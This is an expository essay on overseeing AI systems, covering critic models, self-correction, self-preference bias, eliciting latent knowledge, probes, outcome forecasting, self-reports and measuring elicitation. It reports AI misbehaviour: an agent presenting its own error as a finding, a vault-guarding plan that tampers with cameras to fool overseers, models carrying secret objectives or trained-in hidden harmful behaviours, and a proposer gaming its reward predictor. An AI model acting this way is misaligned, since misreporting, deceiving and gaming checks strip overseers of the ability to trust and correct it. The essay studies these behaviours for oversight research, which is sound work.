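OpenAI trained CriticGPT, its 2024 model for critiquing code, using programs with planted bugs. McAleese and colleagues had contractors insert subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and describe each bug as if they had found it in a review. The contractors checked that an existing critic missed the bug at least once in three tries. They then ranked several critiques of the altered program, and CriticGPT learned through RLHF to write critiques that would rank highly.

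Planting bugs in the programs made the critiques easier to grade. Without a known bug to look for, contractors agreed less about which critique was best, and critics trained only on unaltered programs did much worse in automated tests. Small discriminators, which only score programs, struggled to tell altered programs from unaltered ones, although they improved steadily with size.

Contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on planted bugs and 63% of the time on bugs ChatGPT had made itself. The 63% figure better reflects ordinary use, though a human rater had already caught those bugs, so they were probably easier than average. The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. McAleese and colleagues attribute most of the models' lead to the reviewers writing fewer comments, followed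 by gaps in the reviewers' knowledge of particular software libraries.

The models also raised far more false alarms. Their critiques contained more invented bugs and more trivial complaints than people's did, and although CriticGPT had fewer of both than ChatGPT, the researchers still considered the rate quite high. Catches and false alarms tend to rise together, because a longer list is more likely to include the real bug and also more likely to include something that isn't a bug. OpenAI's researchers made the trade-off adjustable. Their system drafted 28 critiques of a program and kept the one with the highest value of

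predicted quality + λ × number of passages criticised.

A higher λ produced longer critiques, which caught more real errors but also reported more that didn't exist. The researchers did not know which setting would be best for training other models. Involving people improved the trade-off between catching errors and inventing them. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments and deleted the ones they didn't believe wrote critiques about as comprehensive as the model's, with fewer false alarms.

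False alarms also complicate CriticGPT's success on training data that a contractor had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem in such an answer, contractors who read the critique agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating, so about three quarters of the reported problems did not. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without any critique, only 6% received similarly poor ratings. CriticGPT may have led contractors to flawed answers at four times the rate of a second review without critiques, or reading its critiques may have made some of them rate more harshly.

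That rate is good for a company searching its training data for mistakes, since the company only has to check the answers the critic flags. A programmer who has to stop and read every comment would find it poor, so OpenAI tuned its later code reviewer to comment less often.

### Errors in a model's own work

By the time OpenAI deployed that reviewer, it was using the same underlying model to write code and to check it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested whether models treat their own errors differently from other people's. Tsui took a question and a wrong answer, such as 3 for 1 + 1, and put the wrong answer either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, which the model could then continue. When the 3 was in the user's message, one model explained that the answer was 2, but when the 3 was in its own reply, it ended the reply without a correction.

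The wording of the error was identical in both cases, so a model that corrects the user must have the knowledge it needs to correct itself. Tsui defines the blind spot as

1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's own) / (accuracy when the error is the user's),

where accuracy is the share of problems on which the model reaches the right final answer despite the error. A value of 0 means that the model does equally well in both cases, and a value of 1 means that it never recovers from its own errors. Across 14 open-source models that had no special training in reasoning, the average was 64.5%.

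Small interventions removed most of this blind spot. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3% on average. Tsui also fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on 5,306 examples of reasoning that contained corrections, which reduced its blind spot by 76%. On school mathematics problems, the model recovered from at most 3% of the errors in its own replies before this training and 36% afterwards. More than 98% of the examples came from outside mathematics, so they are very unlikely to have taught it the arithmetic. The ability to correct these errors was latent in the sense used here. Tsui thinks models don't ordinarily use it because their fine-tuning data is full of polished answers, which almost never contain self-corrections.

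Tsui also found that activations in two of the models differed in a consistent direction depending on whether the user or the model had written the error. When Tsui shifted the activations towards the pattern for a user's message, the models corrected more of their own errors. "Wait" hardly moved the activations in that direction, so it must work in some other way. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) looks for a mathematical explanation of why writing a token would make a model worse at detecting that the token is wrong.

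The word "Wait" also hints that there is an error. Every problem in these tests contained one, so the results can't show how often the same word would lead a model to abandon a correct answer. The 64.5% average blind spot is for an older kind of system. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, had a small or negative blind spot.

Tsui also collected errors that models had made naturally and failed to correct, and showed them to the models as if a user had written them. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. Tsui treats this as a lower bound on how many of the errors they had the knowledge to catch, and asking directly for mistakes might have raised the rate. This figure matters more for oversight than the previous one because an overseer who asks a second copy of a model to check the first copy's work will mostly be dealing with natural errors. Presenting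 these errors as someone else's helps the second copy catch some of them, but it may miss many because both copies lack the same knowledge.

Stronger models also miss their own mistakes in longer projects. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, gives models tasks from its own staff's work and grades the results as it would an employee's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had to evaluate other models. Astra set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities instead of recognizing them as evidence of its own mistake.

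In November 2026 Epoch reported on six models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of them met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) discusses several explanations for why models rate their own output highly. The output may be better, it may be more familiar to the model, or the model may write in a certain style because it regards that style as good. Quality can't be the whole explanation, since earlier studies found that the bias persists after controlling for quality. The remaining explanations, familiarity and style, would both make a model's score a poor guide to whether it has detected any flaws.

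Greater ability doesn't seem to make models less biased towards their own work. In an early study, *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, GPT-4 was much better than two weaker models at recognising its own text, so a more capable judge may have more opportunity to favour text because it wrote it. Jinming Yang and colleagues compared 20 models and found that more advanced ones were no less biased and could be more so, according to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026).

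Self-preference bias is sometimes small. In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, Garg (2026) asked models trained to have different characters to score the same stories. The models favoured stories by their own character or model family only slightly. Judging stories is largely a matter of taste, so the result may not apply to work with clearer standards. Overseers would do better to measure self-preference on the kind of work they want reviewed.

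### When several models review the same paper

Using models from several companies as reviewers should reduce self-preference, but it helps with missed errors only if the models miss different ones. Research papers are a good test of this because conferences keep the human reviews. However, there is no answer key for a paper's weaknesses, so papers are harder to grade than the mathematical solutions in *Hard2Verify*, where annotators could settle whether a step was correct.

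One way around this is to ask which reviews people prefer. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared AI reviews with reviews by well-paid experts that journal editors and authors had judged unusually good, and found the AI reviews better on every measure they could construct. EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 judged those comparisons and Anthropic's Claude wrote the AI reviews. GPT-5.5 was therefore not grading its own text, though the two models could still have had similar preferences. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) reports that former journal editors also preferred the AI reviews in the large majority of blind comparisons, which makes similar preferences between the models a less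 likely explanation.

But people can prefer a review that misses the most important error if it is thorough and clear about everything else. King and Worthington cite two smaller comparisons, one of ratings and one of content. In the first, two editors rated reviews of 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal without knowing which were AI-written, and scored the AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria. In the second, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did on 119 articles in *BMJ Open*.

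In a December 2026 study described in Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026), Yuxiang Wei and colleagues had eight models from different families, including Claude, GPT, Gemini and Kimi, review 1,404 papers submitted to six machine-learning conferences. Even combined, the eight reviews of a paper left out 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had named. As a guide to independent human ratings, the panel was worth about 2.4 to 3 human reviewers. It would have been worth eight if each model had matched one person and they had all made independent mistakes.

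Not all of those omissions are errors by the models. Human reviewers sometimes name weaknesses that aren't real, and the study gave no credit for concerns that only the models raised. Reviewers also agree poorly with one another, so a second group of people would have omitted some of the first group's points too. The overlap between models is harder to dismiss. When the models read one another's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but didn't become more consistent with human ratings.

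Wei and colleagues also asked nine models to decide whether to accept each paper. According to Newsroom America, all nine disagreed with the conference's decision on 11.2% of papers when they had AI reviews, and on 5.8% when they had the human reviews. Some difference was to be expected, because the conferences had based their decisions on those same human reviews. With the AI reviews, all nine models voted to accept one paper that the conference had rejected, but most voted to reject it when given the human reviews. An overseer who saw only the unanimous vote might have counted it as nine independent opinions, even though all nine models had relied on the same AI reviews.

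## Foreseeing consequences that people cannot see

Work can pass a review for errors and still have consequences the overseer would reject. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), a test of coding agents, uses the term "harmful success" for cases in which an agent completes a harmless task but also causes unintended damage, such as weakened access controls. Suppose a user asks an agent to get a shared script running, and the agent does it by opening a folder to everyone on the network. The script works and has no bugs, so the user has little reason to look further.

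Suppose a user asks a model for a script that would let strangers read a folder on a network. To warn the user, the model has to predict the exposure, recognize that the user would object, and report it. It can fail at any of these steps. It may not know how permissions work on that network. It may predict the exposure but treat it as unimportant because the request didn't mention privacy. Or it may leave the exposure out of its reply because the user asked only for a working script. A better prompt might get the model to report an exposure it has predicted, but it can't make up for missing knowledge of the network unless the prompt includes that knowledge.

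Warnings about consequences are also harder to check than critiques, because people can often check a prediction only by waiting, or by trying the action in a copy of the system if they have one. The argument for assisted evaluation is therefore weaker for consequences, because it relies on problems being much easier to check than to find.

### The vault and the diamond

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, asked how to train a model to report what it knows when its trainers can't see the facts for themselves. Their example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. It chooses its actions in three steps:

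1. A predictor takes the camera's view and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show afterwards.
2. People judge some of these predicted videos, and a second model learns to predict their judgements.
3. A search procedure looks for the sequence of actions whose predicted video people would rate best.

People judge many of the sequences by the video because the sequences are too complicated to follow. One sequence might stop a thief, while another might let the thief take the diamond as a tampered camera keeps showing it in place. Both videos look equally good. But the predictor could only predict the second video correctly by accounting for the tampering, so its computation must contain information about the tampering. If people could ask whether the diamond was still there and get an honest answer, they could reject that sequence without understanding how it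 worked.

The obvious method is to add a reporter, a part that uses the predictor's computation to answer questions, and train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters this training could produce. A direct translator puts what the predictor represents about events into human terms. A human simulator answers with what a person watching the video would believe. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* compares two worlds that look identical on camera, one in which the diamond is safe and one in which it is gone, and the human simulator gives the same answers in both.

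Training on human judgements can produce the human simulator for the following reason:

1. Trainers reward an answer when it matches what they believe.
2. In the simple training cases, what they believe is true, so both reporters give the same answers and earn the same reward.
3. The reward therefore doesn't favour the direct translator.
4. The reporters differ only where people can't tell what happened, which is where overseers need the answer.

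Labeling mistakes make this worse. If the trainers label 1,000 cases and glare on the camera fools them in 20, the direct translator matches 980 labels. The human simulator reproduces their mistakes and matches all 1,000, so training selects for it.

One response is to get the labels from someone who knows more than the viewers. A trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool the viewers, and then record what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of, and the operator uses one of them. A viewer who checks only three others will notice nothing, so a reporter that imitates this viewer would lose reward. But a reporter that imitates a viewer who checks all 100 would earn full reward and still miss a plan that relies on a weakness no person could think of.

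Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned this argument into theorems. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if the model itself considers it the most probable. Formally, y is an honest answer to a question about Y if

Pr(Y = y | what the model observes) ≥ Pr(Y = y′ | what the model observes)

for every alternative y′, with probabilities taken from the model's own beliefs. They prove that if evaluators make mistakes in training that follow a learnable pattern, every model that performs optimally under that training simulates the evaluator. If evaluators make no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training that depends only on the model's behaviour may still produce a simulator.

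The second theorem is weaker than the paper's title suggests, because it rules out only a guarantee of honesty. Training might well favour the direct translator. The predictor has already inferred what happened, and Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that translating that inference is the most natural way to answer, though they don't want to rely on that. The theorem also doesn't rule out methods that examine a model's internal state as well as its answers.

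The same problem arises in code review. A model trained on an engineer's labels could learn either to recognise incorrect code or to predict what the engineer would say. Friedl and colleagues point out that even perfect labels don't determine which it learns. The difference would show only on flaws too subtle for the engineer to detect.

### Reading out what a model leaves unsaid

Early evidence that a model's internal state can reveal more than its answers came from models that researchers had trained to give wrong answers. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and to make a systematic error when the name Bob appeared. On addition problems, the error was to accept sums whose first digit was one too high, such as 23 + 14 = 47.

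The researchers then trained probes on the models' activations using only Alice's easy questions, and tested them on Bob's hard ones. They scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a true statement above a false one, and reported the share of the possible improvement that it recovered:

(probe's score − untruthful score) / (truthful score − untruthful score).

On hard questions, the untruthful score averaged 0.53 and the truthful score 0.87. The best type of probe recovered 75% of that gap, for a score of about 0.79. It recovered 89% when the test questions were no harder than the training questions.

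So a probe can often find the right answer while the model gives a wrong one. However, these models had learned to answer correctly when the prompt included Alice's name, so their training ensured that they had the knowledge, and their errors followed a simple rule triggered by a single word. A model that learned to mislead people during ordinary training might represent the truth in a form that is harder for a probe to find.

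*Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, October 2026) compared what probes can read from language models with what the models can state. It looked at three properties of a user's request: whether it needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or other processing, and whether it asks for a change in the world, such as a booking. Probes on Llama 3.1 8B got all three right for 94% of requests. When the researchers defined the properties in a prompt, gave four examples and asked the same model to classify the requests in words, it got all three right for 68%. Across four models, stated answers were right on all three for 54% to 69% of requests.

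Part of that gap probably arises because the probes learned from 1,600 labelled requests and the prompted models saw only four, so the probes had far more opportunity to learn where the researchers drew the line between categories. Classifiers that used only the text of the requests, without any activations, scored 83% to 86%. The probes had a clearer advantage on requests with misleading wording, where they scored about 60% and the text-only classifiers scored less than 40%.

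The property closest to a consequence was whether the request asks for a change in the world. The Llama probe was right about this 99% of the time, and the model's stated answer was right 98% of the time. Even this property concerns the wording of the request, so "Find a hotel" counts as asking for no change, whatever happens next.

A model may not use the information that a probe can decode from its activations. For example, a probe might decode which language a program's comments are in, even if that has no effect on how the model looks for bugs. Researchers can test whether a model uses the information by altering the activations and seeing whether its behaviour changes, as Tsui did with the self-correction blind spot. Choo and colleagues didn't test whether their models used the three properties when choosing tools.

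### How well models predict outcomes

A probe can't read out a consequence that the model never predicted. Machine-learning experiments are a convenient test of prediction because researchers can run them and compare the results with the predictions. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) tested five frontier models on 288 changes to machine-learning programs. AI models proposed the changes, half meant to improve the program's score and half to worsen it, and the five models predicted the new score after each change. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, predicted the right direction for 82% of the changes, and the worst, Kimi K3, for 69%. For Opus 5.5, predictions and outcomes shared about half of their variation (R² = 0.49).

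All five models underestimated large effects. Where the real change was two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 predicted about 1.2 on average, a slope of 0.61. Some underestimation is expected, because a forecaster with incomplete information should predict less extreme changes than the ones that occur. For a perfectly calibrated forecaster, this slope would equal R². Opus 5.5's slope is higher than its R² of 0.49, so for a given prediction, the real change was on average only about 80% (0.49/0.61) of the predicted size. Prompting the model to make bolder predictions would therefore make them worse. It lacks information about which changes will have large effects, and overseers most need to know about those changes.

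That could be a failure of elicitation if the model had the information and didn't use it. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, found evidence that models lack the information. They asked models to rank proposed experiments by likely benefit, with and without records of earlier experiments in the prompt. Across five research settings, the records raised the average correlation between predicted and real rankings from 0.51 to 0.77. In one setting, increasing reasoning effort from low to maximum raised the correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding the records at low effort raised it to 0.89. Adding the records counts as teaching because they contain facts about what happened. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) also found that small models fine-tuned on past results could beat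 frontier models at predicting which of two research ideas would do better.

Prediction is harder in the natural sciences. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) collected 405 questions about the results of recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. Models from late 2025 and earlier answered 14% to 26% correctly, and human experts about 20%. The experts were much better at judging which of their own predictions to trust. Their accuracy rose from about 5% on the outcomes they considered least predictable to about 80% on those they considered most predictable. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% however confident they were. Overseers can't use confidence like that to decide which warnings to investigate, so they would have to check them all.

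A model's predictions are also less accurate for plans that were selected because it predicted good results, which is how the vault's search procedure selects them. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to propose changes to how language models are built. They rewarded it according to the benefit that GPT-6 Sol predicted for each change, because running every experiment would have cost too much. Early in training, the predictor picked the better of two proposals 72% of the time. By the end, this had fallen to 37%, worse than chance, because the proposer had learned to produce the kinds of change that the predictor overrated. In a second version, the researchers occasionally tested some of the top-rated proposals and gave the predictor the results, which kept its accuracy above 60%.

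The predictor in this experiment was wrong, whereas the vault's predictor has the right information but doesn't report it. Overseers who use forecasts to choose plans have to worry about both problems. The remedy Lin and colleagues used isn't available when the outcome to be tested is a disaster.

### From a prediction to a safer action

Some safety systems for AI agents have a model predict the effects of each action before the agent takes it. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested the predictions and how agents used them in office-style computer tasks and simulated household tasks. Overall accuracy was a poor guide to how well a model detected risky actions. If 5 of 100 actions are risky, a predictor that approves all 100 is 95% accurate but misses every risky one. Several models caught far fewer risks when they had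 to look beyond the next action.

Agents also made poor use of the predictions. On the computer tasks, they changed their action about nine times in ten after consulting a predictor, but safety improved in at most 20% of the cases the researchers counted. Blocking actions that the predictor flagged as risky worked better for some models. It raised the safety score of one agent, Qwen3.5-27B, from 76.8 to 85.1 out of 100.

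The researchers then altered the predictions to test whether their content mattered. Replacing the content with irrelevant text raised the same agent's safety score by another 3.5 points. Inverting the predictions raised the safety score to 90.1, but the agent's task-completion score fell from 82.4 to 13.7. An agent that gets almost nothing done has few chances to break a rule, so a better safety score does not by itself show that the agent understood a warning.

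Predicting outcomes in words may still help an agent use what it already knows. *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (2026) found that when agents imagine the results of their actions, much of the benefit comes from restating, when they choose, what they already know. That would make imagining results a form of elicitation. It also means that imagining them adds little when the agent doesn't know the relevant facts. The paper warns that an agent that trusts an optimistic simulation may act when the conditions for success don't hold.

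### Training models to report on themselves

A model may predict a consequence and recognize that it matters, yet still not disclose it. Researchers have had some success training models to disclose what they are doing. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges in which it answered a school-level question, sometimes wrongly, and then said honestly whether its answer was true. They then gave it long tasks whose instructions included a secret objective. In one, the instructions told it to plan a day trip for a user, share the user's location with an outside address, and keep the sharing confidential.

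When the researchers asked directly about hidden objectives, the original GPT-4.1 never admitted to having one. The fine-tuned model almost always did, and very rarely confessed when it had none. Its F1 score, which combines the share of hidden objectives caught with the share of confessions that were true, was 0.98, compared with 0 for the original. The training examples did not mention secret objectives, so they brought out the model's willingness to disclose its objectives without teaching it what they were. The fine-tuned model still pursued the objectives as often as before.

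Questions about harm worked less well than direct questions about hidden objectives. One reason is that some objectives, such as booking needlessly expensive flights, were undesirable without being obviously harmful. Li and colleagues also suspect that earlier training makes models reluctant to describe themselves as harmful. An overseer may therefore learn more by asking what the model was trying to do than by asking only whether an action was harmful.

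OpenAI's work on confessions likewise trains models to report their own violations. Reporting a violation is easier than warning of a consequence in one respect, because the instruction and the action are both already in the record, so the model has to compare them but doesn't have to predict anything.

Models are worse at reporting behaviour acquired in training than an objective written in their instructions. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) fine-tuned models to have seven hidden behaviours, such as slipping a poisonous ingredient into fish recipes. An earlier method of training self-reports revealed some of these behaviours every time and others never. Where it failed, it reported the wrong behaviour more than 95% of the time. Kutsyk and Zieliński's method, which trains a separate reporting add-on for each model from that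 model's fine-tuning data, gave some correct reports for all seven behaviours and roughly halved the rate of false reports.

Some of these reports described broad misbehaviour that a person reading the fine-tuning data might not have expected, which comes closer to revealing a hidden consequence. But the model was describing a disposition it already had, and the researchers knew what to look for.

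### Where the evidence is thinner than for errors

Researchers can plant a bug, record where it is, and count how many reviewers find it. Saunders and colleagues used this method to show that a model's critiques help people find more flaws. Researchers could run a similar experiment on consequences by planting a harmful side effect in work that otherwise does what the user asked. They would then count how often the model warns about the side effect without a hint, and how often the warning leads a person to a better decision.

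The experiments on prediction and self-report test parts of this. Bansal and colleagues asked for a forecast of a particular score, so their models didn't have to work out which effects mattered. Li and colleagues asked about hidden objectives, so their model didn't have to raise the subject. Success on either task is weak evidence that a model would warn people about an effect nobody had asked about.

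Researchers can plant only side effects they have thought of. They could hide these from the people in the experiment, but they couldn't use this method to measure how often a model reports consequences that no person would have foreseen.

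## Prompting and fine-tuning: uncovering an ability or teaching one

Overseers who want more error reports and warnings from a model can change its prompt or fine-tune it. Either method can bring out an ability the model already had or add a new one. A prompt may supply a method that the model lacked, even though prompting doesn't alter the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Fine-tuning does alter the weights, but a single example may be enough to get a model to use a skill it learned in pretraining.

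Whether an ability is already latent in a model or has to be taught affects who can make use of it. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) points out that people with limited resources may be able to elicit a latent ability with little data and computing power. Teaching a missing ability takes more information, so the barrier is higher and easier to predict.

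### What a prompt can teach

Suppose a company requires every function that deletes records to write to a log first. No model could know this private rule from pretraining. A prompt that states the rule and works through an example can teach a model to flag violations, but only for the rest of that conversation. In a new conversation without the rule, the model will miss them again because its weights haven't changed.

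*Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (Nguyen, Jiang and Kong, 2026) measures how much a description can teach by counting the worked examples it replaces. In the paper's test problem, a learner must find d hidden numbers that turn an input into an output. It can learn them from noisy examples or from a description that gives their approximate values. The description's precision, c, is one divided by the variance of its errors.

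If the learner knows almost nothing beforehand, its expected squared error with the description alone is d/c. With t examples and no description, the error is d/(t − d − 1). These are equal when

t = c + d + 1.

A description of five numbers with c = 100, where each value is typically off by 0.1, is therefore equivalent to about 106 examples, so a model can learn as much from a few lines of text as from a small training set.

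Much of this value disappears if the description might be about the wrong task. When one description in ten is irrelevant and the learner can't tell which, a description is worth only about 4.7 examples even to an ideal learner, because it has to allow for the description being irrelevant. Once the learner has seen 100 examples, it can check the description against them, and the description is then worth about 83 more. Worked examples in a prompt can therefore both illustrate a method and give the model evidence that the method applies.

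Real language models often fell short of the ideal learner. When they had to answer immediately, all the models that Nguyen and colleagues tested made far too little use of a very precise description, even though the prompt stated how precise it was. Most came close to the ideal when they could reason first. A model can therefore fail even when its prompt contains all the information it needs, and an evaluator who turns reasoning off may mistake that failure for a missing ability.

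How much a prompt teaches also depends on whether the model has enough background to use it. *A Theory of Understanding* (2026) argues that instruction aimed at a target does little until the learner has the prerequisites. For example, an explanation of how to spot a certain memory error might teach a model that understands how programs use memory, but be useless to one that doesn't.

Worked examples can help even when they teach nothing about the answers. Researchers have found that examples in a prompt improve performance even if their labels are random. Chlon and Huang (2026), in *When Thoughts Become Memory*, explain this by splitting the average benefit of a context, in bits saved when predicting the right answer, into three parts:

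benefit = information stored about the answer + prior repair − decoding loss.

Prior repair corrects which kinds of answer the model generally treats as likely. For example, film reviews with random labels still show that each answer should be "positive" or "negative", so the model stops treating a paragraph of discussion as likely. Decoding loss is the shortfall caused by the model's imperfect use of the information it has stored. The same equation applies to fine-tuning, except that the weights store the information.

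Chlon and Huang separate the effect of content from that of form by deleting part of a context, rerunning the model, and comparing the result with what happens when they delete a part that has the same form but irrelevant content. An overseer could use a similar comparison on a code reviewer. Suppose the reviewer catches 20 of 100 planted bugs with no examples, 50 with three worked critiques in the prompt, and 35 when the overseer replaces those with equally long critiques of unrelated faults. Half of the improvement came from the form of the examples. The other half depended on their content, which may only have prompted the reviewer to use a method it had already learned. The overseer could check this by asking a fresh copy of the model to explain the method without showing it the examples.

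Some prompts are made by training. A soft prompt, for example, is a list of numbers that takes the place of words in the prompt, and developers adjust those numbers by training on examples. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* names prompting and fine-tuning for a particular task as the two common ways to elicit an ability, and counts a soft prompt as fine-tuning. The model's weights stay fixed, but the soft prompt can store information from the examples, so checking whether the weights changed is a poor way to tell whether the model learned anything.

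### Measuring what fine-tuning adds

Test scores also don't show whether fine-tuning elicited an ability or taught one. A model with a latent ability and a model with none may both start at chance and reach 95% after fine-tuning. Donoway and colleagues proposed excess description length (EDL) to measure how many bits of generalizable information the training examples contributed.

The measure starts from the model's loss. If the model gives probability p to the correct answer, its loss on that answer is −log₂ p bits. The loss is 1 bit for a coin-toss guess at a yes-or-no label and about 0.1 bit for a prediction with 93% confidence in the correct label. The loss is also the length of the message needed to send the answer to someone who has the same model, because good codes give short messages to likely answers.

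Donoway and colleagues use this to derive EDL from a story in which Alice wants Bob to end up with the model she trained on her set of questions and answers.

1. Alice and Bob start with identical models and agree on a training procedure. Bob has the questions but not the answers.
2. Alice sends the first answer, using a code based on the current model's predictions. This takes as many bits as the model's loss on that answer.
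3. Both train their models on the answer, so the models stay identical.
4. They repeat this for all n examples. The total message is the sum of the losses, each from just before the model trained on that example.
5. The finished model still can't predict new answers perfectly. It would need its average test loss, in bits, for every fresh answer, or n times that for n of them.

The difference between the total message and this remainder is what the model absorbed:

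EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L(test).

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on the i-th example before the model trains on it, so it measures how surprising the answer was at that stage. L(test) is the finished model's average loss on new examples of the same kind. Training may go through the data many times, but only the first pass counts towards the sum, because Bob has all the answers after that.

In a hypothetical case, developers fine-tune two models on the same 100 yes-or-no labels. Both begin by guessing and finish with a test loss of 0.1 bit. The first already has the skill, and two examples are enough to get it to use that skill for the task. The second has to learn the skill, and its loss falls evenly across the 100 examples.

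| | Elicited | Taught |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on the first label | 1.0 bit | 1.0 bit |
| Loss on the second label | 0.3 bits | Just under 1.0 bit |
| Loss on the other 98 labels | 0.1 bit each | Falls evenly to 0.1 bit |
| Sum of the losses | 11.1 bits | About 55 bits |
| 100 × final test loss | 10 bits | 10 bits |
| EDL | 1.1 bits | About 45 bits |

Adding up how far each loss exceeds 0.1 gives the same totals. In the elicited model, only the first two labels contribute, with 0.9 and 0.2 bits. In the taught model, the excess falls from 0.9 to 0, averaging 0.45 bits over 100 labels. The two models end with the same score, but the taught model gained about forty times as much information.

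EDL excludes anything the model merely memorises. If coin tosses decided 100 labels, a model that gave both outcomes equal probability would lose 1 bit on each. The finished model would still lose 1 bit on each new label, however well it remembered the old ones, so the EDL would be 100 − 100 = 0 bits.

A model that fails to learn a skill also has a low EDL, so a low EDL indicates elicitation only if performance has improved a lot. A toy task from Donoway and colleagues, made up of K separate concepts, illustrates this. The model masters each concept after one example, which lowers its loss on that concept's questions by 1 bit. With K = 100, their formula gives an EDL of about 0.5 bits after ten random examples, when the model has seen about a tenth of the concepts. The EDL rises to 54 bits after 180 examples and almost 100 bits after 1,000.

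In the toy task, the EDL per example rises from about 0.05 bits to 0.3 and then falls to 0.1. The initial rise occurs because more of the task becomes predictable as the model learns concepts. In the worked example, the elicited model's total EDL would stay at 1.1 bits however many examples follow, so its EDL per example would fall from the start. Donoway and colleagues propose a rise followed by a fall as a signature of teaching, and a fall from the start as a signature of elicitation. Evaluators can look for these patterns by training on datasets of different sizes.

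### How little training it can take

Experiments suggest that training can elicit an ability by changing very few of a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, a 2025 NeurIPS paper, limited how many parameters training could change. Adjusting only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. If the pretrained model scored 20% and the fully fine-tuned one 60%, for instance, recovering half of the gap would mean scoring 40%. Adjusting thousands to tens of thousands of parameters recovered 95% of the gap.

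The smaller figure is the stronger evidence of latent ability. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters can hold at most 1,600 bits, or 200 bytes, about two or three sentences of plain text, which leaves very little room for a new skill. Ten thousand parameters can hold 20,000 bytes, the length of a substantial set of instructions, so teaching could explain more of the 95% result, although the parameters may have stored much less than that. The researchers treat their counts as upper bounds because a better choice of parameters might achieve the same results with fewer.

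*Bits That Count*, a 2026 ICML paper, used EDL to compare eliciting an ability with teaching one. It found that when the model already had the ability, a few bits in a single example could often unlock a large share of its maximum performance. Teaching took orders of magnitude more information to reach comparable performance. The tasks included arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning.

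One example can have this large an effect when the model only needs to learn which of its abilities to use. Donoway and colleagues give the question "What is 2 + 2?", which could call for "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". If a model can already produce all three answers and they are equally likely, identifying the intended one takes log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of information. One sample answer provides that information without teaching the model any addition.

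With short labels, this works only when there are few candidate rules. A yes-or-no label carries at most one bit on average, so picking one rule from 1,024 equally likely ones takes at least ten labels on average. Donoway and colleagues state a proposition in which one label picks out the right rule from a larger set, but its two conditions can both hold only when the number of candidate rules equals the number of possible labels. The general idea doesn't depend on this proposition. A full worked solution can also carry far more bits than a yes-or-no label, so a single example may contain a good deal of information.

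Controlled tests of prior knowledge answer the objection that these studies are circular, classifying tasks as elicited because the models learned them quickly and then reporting that elicited tasks need little information. In experiments that Donoway and colleagues preview, researchers first taught models a skill, such as multiplication written with operator symbols, and then measured how much information a related task required. The researchers therefore knew that the ability was present because they had taught it. Teaching the skill beforehand cut the information required by a factor of roughly 10 to 100 and changed the pattern from that of teaching to that of elicitation. *Bits That Count* also reports controlled tests that link the patterns to prior knowledge, but the two papers probably describe the same experiments, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

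Another test is to fine-tune models of different ability on the same data. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* fine-tuned three sizes of the Qwen2.5 model on as few as 29 written-out solutions from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model. The 32-billion-parameter model recovered substantial reasoning performance, while the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models gained little or got worse. If 29 solutions had been enough to teach reasoning from scratch, the smaller models should have benefited too. The comparison isn't conclusive, since larger models may learn more from the same examples, but the pre-teaching experiments don't have that problem.

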